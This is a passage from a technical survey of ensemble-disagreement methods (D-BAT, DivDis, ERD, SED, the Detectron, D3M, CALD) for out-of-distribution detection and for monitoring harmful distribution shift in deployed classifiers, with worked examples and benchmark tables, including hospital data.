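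L(h₁, f) ≤ maximum of L(h₁, h₂) over all h₂ in F

The left side requires OOD labels, but the right side does not. The model that attains the maximum fits the training data and otherwise contradicts h₁ as much as possible, like the classifier that Rejectron looks for in each round. D-BAT approximates it by training h₂ to minimise

loss of h₂ on the training data + α × agreement between h₁ and h₂ on unlabelled OOD inputs

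where α is a weight that the engineer chooses. The engineer trains h₁ first and then holds it fixed. Training both models together was less stable, and it could lose the simplest rule, which may turn out to be the right one.

For two classes, the agreement on an input is

A = −ln[p₁(0) p₂(1) + p₁(1) p₂(0)]

where p₁ and p₂ are the two models' probabilities for classes 0 and 1. The expression in brackets is the chance that two labels differ if one is drawn from each prediction. Take an X-ray of clear lungs from a portable scanner, and suppose that h₁ relies on the scanner's mark and gives pneumonia a probability of 0.9. The penalty then depends on h₂ as follows:

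| Probability of pneumonia from h₂ | Chance that the labels differ | Agreement A |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18 | 1.71 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82 | 0.20 |

To lower the penalty, h₂ must classify this patient as healthy while still labelling the training X-rays correctly, and it can do both by relying on the lungs. With more than two classes, the engineer treats one model's predicted class as the first outcome and groups all other classes as the second.

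Pagliardini and colleagues prove a simple version of this result. In their setting, two yes-or-no features both match the label on all the training data, and h₁ uses the first. If the features conflict on some of the unlabelled inputs, the model that minimises D-BAT's objective uses only the second. The result depends on these conflicting inputs, because if every unlabelled X-ray showed either both signs of pneumonia or neither, the two rules would give the same prediction on all of them.

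### What the second model learns

The main experiments measured accuracy on test data drawn from a different distribution than the training data. In two of the data sets, each image had a handwritten 0 or 1 above a picture of clothing (a coat or a dress) in one set, or a vehicle (a car or a truck) in the other. Both halves of the image predicted the label in the training data, but only the lower half did in the test data. Waterbirds shows water birds and land birds against backgrounds that match the bird in 95% of training images. Office-Home has 65 kinds of object in different visual styles, and Camelyon17 has tissue images from different hospitals for cancer detection.

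The classifiers in the first pair of result columns below were trained to disagree on unlabelled images from the test distribution. Those in the second pair were trained to disagree on images from other distributions, such as scans from a third hospital, or digits placed above frogs and cats instead of vehicles.

| Data set | Ordinary, test images available | D-BAT, test images available | Ordinary, other images | D-BAT, other images |
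|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | 12.3% | 90.2% | 27.1% | 90.1% |
| Digit and clothing | 52.9% | 94.8% | 52.9% | 89.0% |
| Digit and vehicle | 50.0% | 73.3% | 50.0% | 58.0% |
| Waterbirds | 86.0% | 88.7% | – | – |
| Office-Home | 50.4% | 51.1% | 51.7% | 51.7% |
| Camelyon17 | 80.3% | 93.1% | 80.3% | 88.8% |

D-BAT helped most where a shortcut predicted the training labels perfectly, and hardly at all on Office-Home. Each figure is for the better of two ensemble members, chosen by accuracy on labelled validation images. For the three data sets with digits, the shortcut was broken in the same way in the validation and test images. The disagreement term therefore produced a member that used the harder feature, but that member was identified using labels.

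*Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) introduced DivDis, which makes this choice an explicit second step. DivDis first trains several heads to fit the labelled data while lowering the mutual information between their predictions on unlabelled data, then uses a few new labels to select one head. This mutual information is measured between two heads' predictions across a set of inputs, and is zero when one head's prediction gives no information about the other's. The disagreement score of the same name compares ensemble members on a single input.

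Pagliardini and colleagues object that two heads with opposite answers on every input have the highest possible mutual information, because each answer determines the other. DivDis minimises mutual information, so it would rate the most different pair as the least diverse. They demonstrate this with points in four quadrants, only two of which, opposite each other, have labels. If the first classifier has a horizontal boundary, maximising disagreement in the unlabelled quadrants gives the second a vertical boundary, while minimising mutual information gives it a diagonal one that mixes both features.

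Whether the objection applies depends on the unlabelled data. If half of new patients have cloudy lungs and half, independently, have the scanner's mark, the lung rule and the mark rule agree on half of the patients and have zero mutual information. This pair therefore fits DivDis's objective exactly. D-BAT also penalises agreement on patients for whom both rules are right, and only the training loss limits the penalty's effect on those patients.

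Rubinstein, Scimeca and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection*, reran DivDis and D-BAT on Waterbirds with four members. They measured accuracy on the worst-classified combination of bird and background. With ordinary training, the best member scored 76.5% and the ensemble 72.0%. DivDis raised these to 87.2% and 78.3%, while D-BAT scored 78.3% on both. For DivDis, using the best member therefore worked much better than averaging all four. They picked that member by its test accuracy, so selecting a member with only a few labels could score at most 87.2%.

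To test uncertainty estimates, Pagliardini and colleagues trained four networks on five CIFAR-10 classes, used images from the other five as the data on which the networks should disagree, and tested on OOD images from CIFAR-100. Ordinary ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout often gave the OOD images a top probability above 0.9, while most of D-BAT's top probabilities were below 0.7. D-BAT's accuracy was 91.2%, compared with 92% for the ordinary ensemble. The confidence comparison covers only OOD images, so it does not show how many familiar images D-BAT also classified with less confidence.

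### Giving a whole batch one false label

Țifrea and colleagues designed their method, Ensembles with Regularized Disagreement (ERD), specifically for detection. They have in mind a hospital that collects unlabelled X-rays during the week and then checks them for a new disease. The procedure is as follows:

1. Train a classifier on the labelled data.
2. Choose a different known class for each member of the ensemble.
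3. For each member, give every input in the unlabelled batch that member's class as its label, whatever the input shows.
4. Fine-tune a copy of the classifier on the labelled data and this artificially labelled batch together.
5. Keep the version of each member from the point in fine-tuning when its accuracy on held-out familiar inputs was highest.
6. Flag an input if the average total variation distance between pairs of members exceeds a threshold.

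In one experiment, the known classes were the first five of CIFAR-10 (aeroplanes, cars, birds, cats and deer). Suppose one member labels the whole batch "aeroplane", another "bird" and a third "cat". The batch has about 500 deer, but the training set has 4,000 deer with the correct label. The correct labels outweigh the false ones early in fine-tuning, so all three members still recognise a deer. The training set has no labelled frogs to offset the false labels, so the members soon learn to call a frog an aeroplane, a bird and a cat respectively. If fine-tuning went on too long, they would memorise the false labels on deer as well.

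Țifrea and colleagues prove that a suitable stopping time exists for a two-layer network under simplified conditions. The data must form tight clusters of similar size, with clusters from different classes well separated. If only a small fraction of the labels in each cluster are false, with high probability the network at that time fits all the training labels, assigns the artificial label to every OOD input in the batch, and still gives every familiar input its correct label. The proof builds on an earlier theorem that networks learn isolated wrong labels late in training.

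With five classes, the proposition allows false labels on at most one sixteenth of each cluster, or about 6%. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, about 500 of the 4,500 deer, or 11%, have false labels. The proposition therefore does not cover this experiment, although it explains why ERD can work.

### Detection of new classes

The hardest tests used half the classes of a data set for training and the other half as near-OOD inputs. The unlabelled batch contained equal numbers of familiar and new images. ERD used three small ResNet-20s, and the ordinary ensemble used five.

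Two of the rival methods also used the batch. Maximum classifier discrepancy, which Yu and Aizawa proposed in 2019, trains one classifier to make confident predictions on the unlabelled images and another to make uncertain ones, then detects OOD inputs from the difference. The other method trains a single network to distinguish training images from the batch, and stops training early so that the network doesn't reject the whole batch. The table lists AUROC first, then the share of familiar images flagged when the detector catches 95% of new ones.

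| Detector | House numbers | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ensemble | 0.92, 31% | 0.80, 61% | 0.78, 65% |
| Maximum classifier discrepancy | 0.91, 49% | 0.69, 75% | 0.70, 74% |
| Training-versus-batch classifier | 0.81, 60% | 0.85, 57% | 0.66, 87% |
| ERD | 0.95, 27% | 0.89, 43% | 0.81, 59% |

ERD was best on all three, although it still raised many false alarms. It beat the training-versus-batch classifier, which had the same unlabelled images, so access to new images does not fully explain ERD's results. Maximum classifier discrepancy did poorly even though its settings were chosen using the test OOD data. Țifrea and colleagues found that its two classifiers disagreed too little on the new images.

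Disagreement was also a better score for ERD than the entropy of the averaged prediction, with an average AUROC of 0.94 against 0.77 over six pairs of data sets. For ordinary ensembles, disagreement scored 0.86 and entropy 0.87. This agrees with Xia and Bouganis's finding that chance differences between members add little.

Entropy did worst when CIFAR-100 was the familiar data and house numbers were new, with an AUROC of 0.36, while disagreement scored 1.00. This is probably because five members that confidently predict five different classes have a total entropy of only ln 5 = 1.61. If every member instead splits its probability evenly among the same ten classes on a familiar image, the entropy is ln 10 = 2.30, so the familiar image is rated as more unusual than the new one.

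A vision transformer pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet outperformed ERD with five members on split CIFAR-10 (AUROC 0.97 against 0.93) and split CIFAR-100 (0.90 against 0.82). However, its pretraining images included the CIFAR classes. On X-rays of unknown diseases in one collection, the transformer scored 0.54 and ERD scored 0.77.

On a broader medical benchmark of X-rays and retinal images, ERD had an average AUROC of 0.91, compared with 0.85 for the best other method. That average includes easy cases, such as images of a completely different kind. All methods did much worse on new diseases alone, though ERD still had the highest average. On new diseases in the NIH collection of chest X-rays, its AUROC was 0.46, no better than guessing. In the medical tests, Țifrea and colleagues measured detection on the same unlabelled images they had used for fine-tuning.

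### Disagreement without an unlabelled batch

Many systems have no batch of new inputs to train on, or cannot wait for one. The engineer can then create inputs for disagreement by altering the training data. Bagnall, Bunescu and Stewart (2017), in *Training Ensembles to Detect Adversarial Examples*, did this with random noise. Their five networks learned to label clean images correctly, while a penalty applied to noisy copies:

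loss on clean images + λ × average of Σ p_k q_k over pairs of members

where p and q are two members' predictions for the same noisy image. The sum is the chance that labels drawn from the two predictions match. To detect unusual inputs, each member ranks the classes from most to least likely, starting at 0. The ensemble adds up the ranks for each class and flags the input if even the lowest total is too high.

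The experiments aimed to detect adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker has altered slightly to cause a mistake. On CIFAR-10, the ensemble detected 99.8% of examples from a simple one-step attack and 68.1% from a stronger one. An attacker who knows the disagreement score can optimise against it. The detection rate for another attack fell from 48.8% to 27.1% when the attacker also tried to keep the ensemble members in agreement.

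Pagliardini and colleagues instead searched for altered inputs by changing each training point slightly in the direction that made the models disagree most. This worked for points on a plane but not for deep networks on images, where a tiny change can nearly always produce disagreement without revealing a different feature.

Rubinstein and colleagues use training images that the ensemble finds hard. Their method, Scalable Ensemble Diversification (SED), trains every member on all the ImageNet labels and adds D-BAT's agreement penalty with a separate weight for each image:

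weight = ensemble's loss on the image / (average loss in its training batch)²

Early in training, the average loss might be 4, so an image with twice that loss has a weight of 8/16 = 0.5. Later, when the average has fallen to 0.5, an image with twice that loss has a weight of 1/0.25 = 4. The penalty therefore grows once the ensemble is good enough for its mistakes to indicate hard images.

To save computation, SED applies the penalty to one random pair of members per batch and trains only the last two layers of a pretrained vision transformer. With five members, an epoch took 53 seconds, compared with 585 seconds when the penalty covered all pairs.

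SED's disagreement score, the Predictive Diversity Score, is the sum over classes of the highest probability that any member gives each class. The published version divides this sum by the number of classes, which does not affect the ranking. Without that division, identical members score 1, and two members that predict (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) score 1.8. For any two members, the score is 1 plus the total variation distance between their predictions.

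| Model | Score | AUROC on iNaturalist | AUROC on Openimages-O | AUROC on heavily distorted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network | Top probability | 0.958 | 0.909 | 0.833 |
| Five networks, different seeds | Diversity score | 0.592 | 0.589 | 0.625 |
| Five networks, varied training settings | Top averaged probability | 0.969 | 0.923 | 0.861 |
| D-BAT | Diversity score | 0.971 | 0.939 | 0.850 |
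| DivDis | Diversity score | 0.969 | 0.939 | 0.851 |
| SED | Diversity score | 0.977 | 0.941 | 0.894 |

Training ensemble members to disagree made the diversity score useful, whereas it was close to useless when members differed only in their seeds. The gain over a well-built ordinary ensemble was much smaller, at 0.008 on iNaturalist. The average energy of SED's members, which does not measure disagreement, also scored 0.977 there. Mutual information among the same members scored only 0.586, so the choice of score matters even when an ensemble is deliberately diverse.

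Anumasa, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection*, train classifiers to disagree on blurred images. They use satellite photographs of land and spiking networks, whose units communicate in brief pulses to save energy on suitable hardware. They freeze each trained network, attach five heads, and randomly blur about 30% of the training images. The heads learn the correct labels on clear images and are rewarded for a large Jensen–Shannon divergence between their predictions on blurred ones.

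Before choosing blur, Anumasa and colleagues measured how much five separately trained networks disagreed on altered images. Strong blur raised the networks' mutual information, a measure of their disagreement, from 0.023 to 0.288, while rotating the images by 90 degrees raised it only to 0.033.

On UCM, a set of aerial photographs, the disagreement term raised the AUROC of mutual information from 0.933 to 0.960 for three transformer networks with 15 heads in total. Five complete networks scored 0.952 and needed more computation. Maximum softmax probability scored higher with the 15 heads, at 0.971, so the training helped the averaged prediction as well as the disagreement score.

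A single-network detector remained competitive in one case. On the same photographs, Mahalanobis distance with one transformer had an AUROC of 0.951, against 0.948 for one transformer with five heads and maximum softmax probability. With a convolutional network, Mahalanobis distance was clearly worse, at 0.834 against 0.899.

None of these heads can use a feature that simplicity bias has already removed from the frozen network. Pagliardini and colleagues raise this problem for an earlier version of maximum classifier discrepancy, in which two heads share a feature extractor. In the coloured-digit example, if the extractor keeps only colour, the heads cannot disagree about shape.

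### Whether the unlabelled data must be of the right kind

These methods can help even when the unlabelled data doesn't match the test data, but a poor match can remove most of the benefit. This matters because a safety system has to handle inputs unlike those it trained on. D-BAT's second pair of columns is the most direct test. On Camelyon17, D-BAT kept 8.5 of its 12.8 percentage points of improvement when the unlabelled images came from a different hospital from the test images. On images of digits above vehicles, it kept only 8.0 of 23.3 points when the unlabelled images showed frogs and other objects instead of vehicles.

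D-BAT can also satisfy its objective without learning a useful feature. If the unlabelled images are easy to tell from the training images, the second model can learn to recognise them and disagree with the first model only on them. Pagliardini and colleagues report that large networks are especially prone to this and need a smaller α. They used values from 1 to 0.000001, and such a wide range makes α hard to set without labelled data from the shifted environment.

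ERD only needs to recognise the OOD images in the unlabelled batch, provided that later ones resemble them. Its theory covers new inputs only if they lie close to a cluster in the batch. Țifrea and colleagues fine-tuned on clear images of the new CIFAR-10 classes and tested on distorted ones. The average AUROC was 0.93 for mild distortions and 0.91 for severe ones, compared with 0.82 and 0.85 for ordinary ensembles. ERD therefore tolerated changes in image quality, but the new classes were the same in both stages, so the test does not show whether it would detect a disease that was absent from the batch.

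The share of new inputs also matters. Half of each batch in the main tests was OOD, which in a hospital would mean a very large outbreak. Țifrea and colleagues report good results over a broad range of shares, and with 500 familiar and 500 new images, ERD still had an AUROC of 0.87 on split CIFAR-10. However, they warn that the method needs at least a few examples from each new class and is unsuitable for rare, isolated anomalies or real-time decisions.

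On ImageNet, the choice of images on which classifiers are trained to disagree made little difference in one comparison but mattered in another. Rubinstein and colleagues trained D-BAT and DivDis to disagree on either of two unusual versions of ImageNet, and the choice changed no AUROC by more than 0.004. But both versions contain known ImageNet classes, and neither method improved much on an ordinary ensemble, so there was little improvement for the choice to affect. They also replaced SED's changing weights with a fixed set of 18,002 images on which a pretrained network had low confidence. This lowered the AUROC on heavily distorted images from 0.896 to 0.845.

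SED and the blurred-image method partly address the objection because they detected new classes without any unlabelled OOD data. Anumasa and colleagues found that changing the number of heads or the weight of the disagreement term had little effect, but blur was the only alteration they used to train the heads. It is not yet known whether another alteration would work as well, or whether blur suits other kinds of photograph.

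### When members disagree too much

In ERD, the length of fine-tuning determines how much the ensemble members disagree. If it is too short, they still agree on images from new classes, and the detector misses those images. Fine-tuning for too long makes them disagree on known classes as well. Different members would then label a deer, which is a known class, as an aeroplane, a bird and a cat, just as they would a frog, which is a new one, and no threshold could separate the two.

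Țifrea and colleagues found that one pass through the data was usually enough for the members to learn the false labels on OOD images, while disagreement on familiar images grew as fine-tuning continued. Choosing when to stop is harder with near-OOD images. On split CIFAR-10, the new classes resembled the known ones, so the members took longer to learn the false labels. Accuracy on familiar images began to fall after about eight passes, before the members had learned all the false labels, and stopping then left some new images undetected.

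Too strong a penalty has a similar effect in D-BAT. If the unlabelled inputs are close to the training data and the first model already labels them correctly, the second model can disagree only by mislabelling them. Pagliardini and colleagues therefore used their smallest penalty weight, α = 0.000001, for Camelyon17.

The version of SED that best detected distorted images classified only 1.0% of ordinary ImageNet images correctly, compared with 85.4% for a single network. On average, its five members gave five different answers to a familiar image. It could still detect distortion because its diversity score was slightly higher on distorted images, averaging 4.46 against 3.98 on ordinary ones. An engineer who used this version would need another model to classify images. A separate version for detecting new classes kept an accuracy of 82.9%.

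AUROC can also improve while errors at the chosen threshold increase. For the convolutional networks of Anumasa and colleagues, the disagreement term raised the AUROC of mutual information from 0.897 to 0.906 on land types similar to the known ones. But at a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images, it raised the share of OOD images accepted from 36.0% to 39.5%. Five separate networks accepted 31.2%.

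An engineer can set the threshold using held-out familiar inputs, but this controls false alarms only on inputs of that kind. Bagnall and colleagues trained the members of their ensemble to disagree on noise, which made the ensemble more likely to flag images with harmless noise. It flagged 4.6% of clean CIFAR-10 images and 39.2% of noisy ones. On handwritten digits, it flagged 0.9% of clean images and 30.4% of noisy ones, even though it classified 97.3% of the noisy digits correctly.

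## Tests for a shift in a whole batch of deployment data

An engineer who runs a deployed classifier has to decide when it should abstain on a single input and when to withdraw or retrain the whole model. These decisions need different evidence. One strange X-ray among thousands is a reason to abstain on that X-ray, but not to withdraw the model. If a hospital's share of patients over 80 doubles, a model that does poorly on old patients will make more mistakes, even if no single record looks unusual.

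A batch test compares a sample of deployment inputs with inputs from the training distribution. The engineer sets the test's significance level, often 5%, which is the false-alarm rate when nothing has changed. The test's power is the share of shifted batches that it detects. A shift is harmful if it lowers the model's accuracy, and a useful monitor should ignore other shifts. Correct labels would show a drop in accuracy directly, but they often arrive late or not at all.

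### How the Detectron works

*A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, by Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan, introduces the Detectron, which is designed to detect harmful shifts from a few unlabelled inputs. Like Rejectron, it looks for classifiers that agree on the training data and disagree on the test inputs. Let f be the deployed classifier, P the labelled training data and Q the new batch. The Detectron trains a constrained disagreement classifier g, with the same model class and training algorithm as f, to disagree with f on as much of Q as possible while performing about as well as f on new inputs from the same distribution as P. If g can easily disagree with f on Q, the training data do not determine the answers there.

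With two classes, g can simply train on the opposite of f's labels. For N classes, Ginsberg and colleagues use the disagreement cross-entropy:

loss on input x = −(1/(N − 1)) × sum of ln g_c(x) over all classes c except f's choice

where g_c(x) is the probability that g gives class c. Suppose there are three classes and f chooses the first. If g predicts (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), the loss is 2.30. If g predicts (0.02, 0.49, 0.49), it is 0.71, close to the minimum of ln 2 = 0.69.

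Training adds this loss over Q, with weight λ = 1/(|Q| + 1), to the ordinary loss over P. The weight serves the same purpose as Rejectron's copied training inputs. If each correct label on P counts as 1 and each disagreement on Q counts as λ, disagreeing on all of Q counts as |Q|/(|Q| + 1), which is less than one correct label on P. With ten inputs in Q, λ is 1/11 and ten disagreements count as 0.91. This argument is exact for label counts but not for cross-entropies, so training also stops if accuracy on held-out familiar data drops by more than 5%.

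The full test has five steps:

1. Train g to agree on P and disagree with f on Q.
2. Set aside the inputs on which g disagrees with f, and train another classifier to disagree on the rest. Continue up to a total of five classifiers.
3. Calculate the disagreement rate, which is the share of Q on which at least one classifier disagrees with f.
4. Repeat steps 1 to 3 on 100 batches of fresh inputs from the training distribution, each the same size as Q.
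5. Report a shift if the rate for Q exceeds the 95th percentile of the rates for the familiar batches.

Suppose a hospital collects ten new records. The first classifier disagrees with f on four, the second on two of the remaining six, the third on one more, and the last two on none. The disagreement rate is 0.7. Of the 100 familiar batches, 80 have rates of 0.3 or less, 16 have a rate of 0.4 and four have a rate of 0.5. The 95th percentile of these rates is 0.4. The Detectron reports a shift only if the new rate is higher than that, so it reports one here.

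The familiar batches provide a necessary baseline because a flexible network can learn to disagree with f on any inputs. In a test with CIFAR-10 images, the gap between the disagreement rates on shifted and familiar batches peaked after about 50 training steps, then shrank as both rates approached 100%.

For each input, a variant of the Detectron averages the predictions of f and the new classifiers and calculates the entropy of that average. It then tests whether these entropies are distributed differently on Q than on familiar batches.

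### Detection with ten samples

Ginsberg and colleagues tested three real shifts caused by differences in how data was collected. CIFAR-10.1 is a later attempt to collect CIFAR-10 again, the Camelyon17 shift is between hospitals, and UCI Heart Disease has patient records from several countries. Accuracy fell under all three shifts. The table gives the share of 100 shifted batches that each test detected at the 5% level, first with 10 inputs per batch and then with 50.

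| Test | CIFAR-10.1 | Camelyon17 | Heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detectron, disagreement | 37%, 83% | 97%, 96% | 24%, 82% |
| Detectron, entropy | 35%, 92% | 97%, 100% | 45%, 100% |
| Ordinary ensemble, disagreement | 23%, 74% | 10%, 13% | 2%, 32% |
| Ordinary ensemble, entropy | 33%, 68% | 14%, 82% | 13%, 64% |
| Comparison of the classifier's output probabilities | 7%, 12% | 16%, 87% | 13%, 46% |
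| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 5%, 4% | 16%, 89% | 11%, 66% |
| Classifier trained to tell the samples apart | 3%, 4% | 11%, 59% | 15%, 98% |
| Maximum mean discrepancy, which compares average learned features | 24%, 5% | 42%, 69% | 9%, 27% |
| H-divergence, which compares model losses on the samples | 2%, 4% | 3%, 23% | 15%, 37% |

On Camelyon17, training the classifiers to disagree made a very large difference. On CIFAR-10.1 with ten images, the Detectron's lead over an ordinary ensemble's entropy was smaller than the standard error of about five percentage points. On the heart disease data, the Detectron used boosted decision trees while most competing methods used a small neural network, so the choice of model may explain part of its lead. The classifier that tells samples apart, which also used trees, matched the Detectron at about 40 records. The ordinary ensemble and two other tests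 matched it at about 100.

### What the theorem proves

The Detectron's theorem concerns a classifier g that agrees with f on the training data and disagrees on Q. Draw n unseen inputs from each distribution and count how often g disagrees with f on each set. The distributions must differ if the deployment count is larger with a probability above

p* = ½(1 − C(2n, n)/4ⁿ)

where C(2n, n) is the number of ways to choose n items from 2n. If the distributions were the same, each count would be equally likely to be the larger, apart from ties. Ties are rarest when g disagrees with f half the time, and their probability is then C(2n, n)/4ⁿ. For n = 10 this is 17.6%, so p* is 41.2%.

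The theorem therefore proves that the inputs have changed, but not that accuracy has fallen. It also requires deployment inputs that g did not train on. Splitting ten records into five for training and five for counting would leave too few for a powerful test, so the Detectron uses all ten for both. It controls false alarms by treating familiar batches the same way. All three benchmark shifts were harmful, so the results do not show how often the Detectron reports harmless ones.

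### Bounding the error after a shift

An engineer may want to know how inaccurate the model could have become. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, derive an upper bound from a second classifier, called a critic. The disagreement discrepancy is the rate at which the critic disagrees with the deployed classifier on deployment inputs, minus the same rate on familiar inputs. If the critic were the true rule, the discrepancy would equal the rise in error exactly. The true rule is unknown, so Rosenfeld and Garg train a critic to make the discrepancy as large as possible. They assume that it is at least as large as the true rule's. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

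deployment error ≤ familiar error + discrepancy + √((n_S + 4n_T) ln(1/δ) / (2n_S n_T))

where n_S and n_T are the numbers of familiar and deployment inputs. Suppose the classifier has an 8% error rate on familiar inputs, and the critic disagrees with it on 5% of familiar inputs and 30% of deployment inputs. With 5,000 of each and δ = 0.01, the bound is 8% + 25% + 5% = 38%. With only 68 deployment inputs, as in the smallest of their tests, the last term grows to 19% and the bound to 52%.

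The assumption is weaker than realizability, because the critic does not have to resemble the true rule. But it is equivalent to the bound, apart from sampling error, so nobody can verify it without labels. It is less likely to hold for networks trained to make familiar and deployment inputs indistinguishable, because that training also limits what a critic can find.

Rosenfeld and Garg tested the bound on 11 image data sets, with both real shifts, such as images from different hospitals, and artificial distortions. Excluding the networks just described, critics that used only the classifier's logits gave a valid bound in 98.9% of cases, but the bound differed from the true error by an average of 15 percentage points. Among the other estimators, the one that underestimated error least often was off by 6.7 points on average, but it was too low in 70% of cases. For the excluded networks, the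 bound was valid in 75% of cases when the critic used logits and in every case when it used the network's full internal features. *ODD* (2025) introduces *overlap-aware* critics, which tighten the bound by allowing more agreement where familiar and deployment inputs overlap.

Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates*, found a flaw in the losses that train both Rosenfeld and Garg's critics and the Detectron's classifiers. With more than two classes, minimising either loss perfectly may not maximise the discrepancy. Suppose there are five classes, and one kind of input is twice as common in deployment as in training. A critic increases the discrepancy by disagreeing with the deployed classifier on such inputs. But if the two distributions are weighted equally, the Detectron's loss is lowest when the critic gives the deployed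 classifier's choice a probability of 1/3 and every other class 1/6, so the critic's top choice still agrees with the deployed classifier's.

Marchant and colleagues replace this loss with −ln(1 − p), where p is the probability the critic gives to the deployed classifier's choice. The critic can then put all the remaining probability on one class. On heart disease records with five levels of severity, the change raised the Detectron's AUROC from 0.821 to 0.908 with ten records. When they repeated the error-bound experiments, the bounds from both losses failed more often than guaranteed when δ was small.

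### Monitoring on hospital records

The Detectron needs its training data after deployment, which may conflict with privacy rules. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) introduces D3M, a monitor that does not need this data after deployment. The last layer of its classifier produces a probability distribution over logits, and D3M samples many alternative sets of predictions for the batch from this distribution. The batch's score is the highest rate at which any set disagrees with the average predictions. As with the Detectron, the engineer compares this score with scores on familiar batches.

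With ten inputs, D3M detected 38% of shifts on the heart disease data, 40% on CIFAR-10.1 and 89% on Camelyon17. These rates look similar to the Detectron's, but D3M ran at a 10% significance level, while the figures it was compared with match those that Ginsberg and colleagues obtained at 5%. D3M's heart disease result also had a standard deviation of 19 percentage points across ten runs.

The same study used hospital records to predict death within 14 days. A model trained on records from before 2018 lost little or no accuracy in later half-year periods, and D3M rarely raised an alarm. To create a harmful shift, the researchers trained a model on patients aged 18 to 52 and tested it on mixtures with other age groups. D3M and the methods compared with it all detected this shift. For the hospital records, the evidence of detection therefore comes from an artificial shift, since the real change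 over time tested only for false alarms.

In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) studied real harmful changes without using disagreement. They used records of 143,049 patients in seven Toronto hospitals, and their model also predicted death within 14 days. They used artificial noise and swapped features to choose a detector, then applied it to differences between hospitals, changes in laboratory testing and the COVID-19 pandemic. The detector compared the model's output probabilities by maximum mean discrepancy.

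The detector found shifts when the numbers of two types of blood test changed at one hospital, and the model's AUROC for respiratory diseases fell by 0.12. An upgrade to a third blood test caused no detectable shift. A comparison of the whole pandemic period with earlier data showed no shift, but a 14-day moving window revealed one in April 2020, during the first wave. The best settings for deciding when to update the model used 1,000 hospital stays for each shift test, far more than the Detectron's ten records.

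Subasri and colleagues report that updating the model after detected shifts raised its AUROC by 0.44 during the pandemic, compared with leaving it unchanged. Since AUROC cannot exceed 1, the unchanged model must have scored 0.56 or less, which is hard to reconcile with the 0.75 to 0.87 they report for the main diagnostic groups.

Continuous monitoring also produces more false alarms. A test at the 5% level, run on independent batches every week for a year, has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm even if nothing changes. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) controls false alarms over a continuing stream by monitoring estimated errors instead of true ones. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) tracked AI-drafted clinical notes and clinicians' edits to them at the University of California, San Francisco. Monitors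 that adapted to the data detected a real product update much faster than fixed ones. The update made the drafts more concise, and clinicians less often had to restructure them or remove irrelevant material, so the shift was at least partly an improvement.

### Alarms about harmless shifts

Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust a PFN*, tested both harmful and benign shifts. They monitored TabPFN and TabICL, two pretrained models that read a table of labelled examples and classify new rows without further training. Their method, CALD, briefly retrains only the model's final layers to label some known examples correctly while contradicting the model's original predictions on the new batch. These two aims conflict more on a familiar batch than on a shifted one, which keeps the loss on the known examples high, so CALD reports a shift when this loss is unusually low.

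The tests used batches of 128 inputs from 14 data sets. Seven shifts counted as harmful because accuracy fell by more than 4.8 percentage points. Averaging the published rates within each group gives the following:

| Method | Harmful shifts detected | False alarms on benign shifts |
|---|---|---|
| CALD with TabICL | 95% | 43% |
| CALD with TabPFN | 77% | 53% |
| Maximum softmax probability | 95% | 55% |
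| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 65% | 39% |
| Maximum mean discrepancy | 94% | 83% |

With TabICL, CALD detected harmful shifts no more often than the top probability did, but it raised fewer false alarms. The researchers chose CALD's learning rate using known shifted data, which an engineer would not have, although they report similar average detection with a fixed rate. On records of diabetes patients' readmission to hospital, accuracy rose by 2.3 points, yet CALD raised an alarm on at least 92% of batches, compared with 36% for the top probability.

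Monitors of this kind inevitably raise some false alarms. Accuracy falls only if inputs the model misclassifies become more common, but a monitor without labels also responds to changes among inputs the model classifies correctly. If a hospital admits more patients with an easily recognised disease, the batch changes but accuracy improves. *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model* (2026) found that a shift in tissue images need not reduce performance, and that falling confidence was a more direct warning of lower performance.

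A change in the correct labels can go undetected when the inputs look the same. For example, if a new treatment saves patients who would previously have died, their admission records may look the same as before, but the model's predictions of death become wrong. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) therefore separates tests for changed inputs from tests for lost accuracy, which need labels collected after deployment.

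## Measurements of how disagreement changes with model size and shared training

Most ensembles in the earlier experiments had fairly small members. Large models are so expensive to train that an engineer who wants several will often train copies of one existing model a little further. The usefulness of their disagreement then depends on how it changes with model size and how much of it remains when the models share most of their training.

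### Visible and shared error

A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its logarithmic loss depends on the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Some loss is unavoidable because text is partly unpredictable, and the rest is avoidable error that a better model could remove. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, divide the avoidable error in two, using an identity like that of Abe and colleagues:

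members' average avoidable error = spread + ensemble's avoidable error

The spread is the members' average loss minus the loss of their combined prediction. This part of the error is visible as disagreement among the members. The avoidable error that remains in the combined prediction is the part the members share. It can come from limited model size, or from training data and methods that lead every member to the same mistake.

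To combine predictions, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues average the members' log probabilities and rescale the result to sum to 1. For two members with predictions p and q, the spread on one input is then −ln Σ √(p_k q_k), which an engineer can compute without knowing the correct token. Suppose there are only two possible tokens, and the first is certain to come next:

| Members' probabilities for the correct token | Average loss | Visible part | Shared part |
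|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 1.204 | 0.511 | 0.693 |
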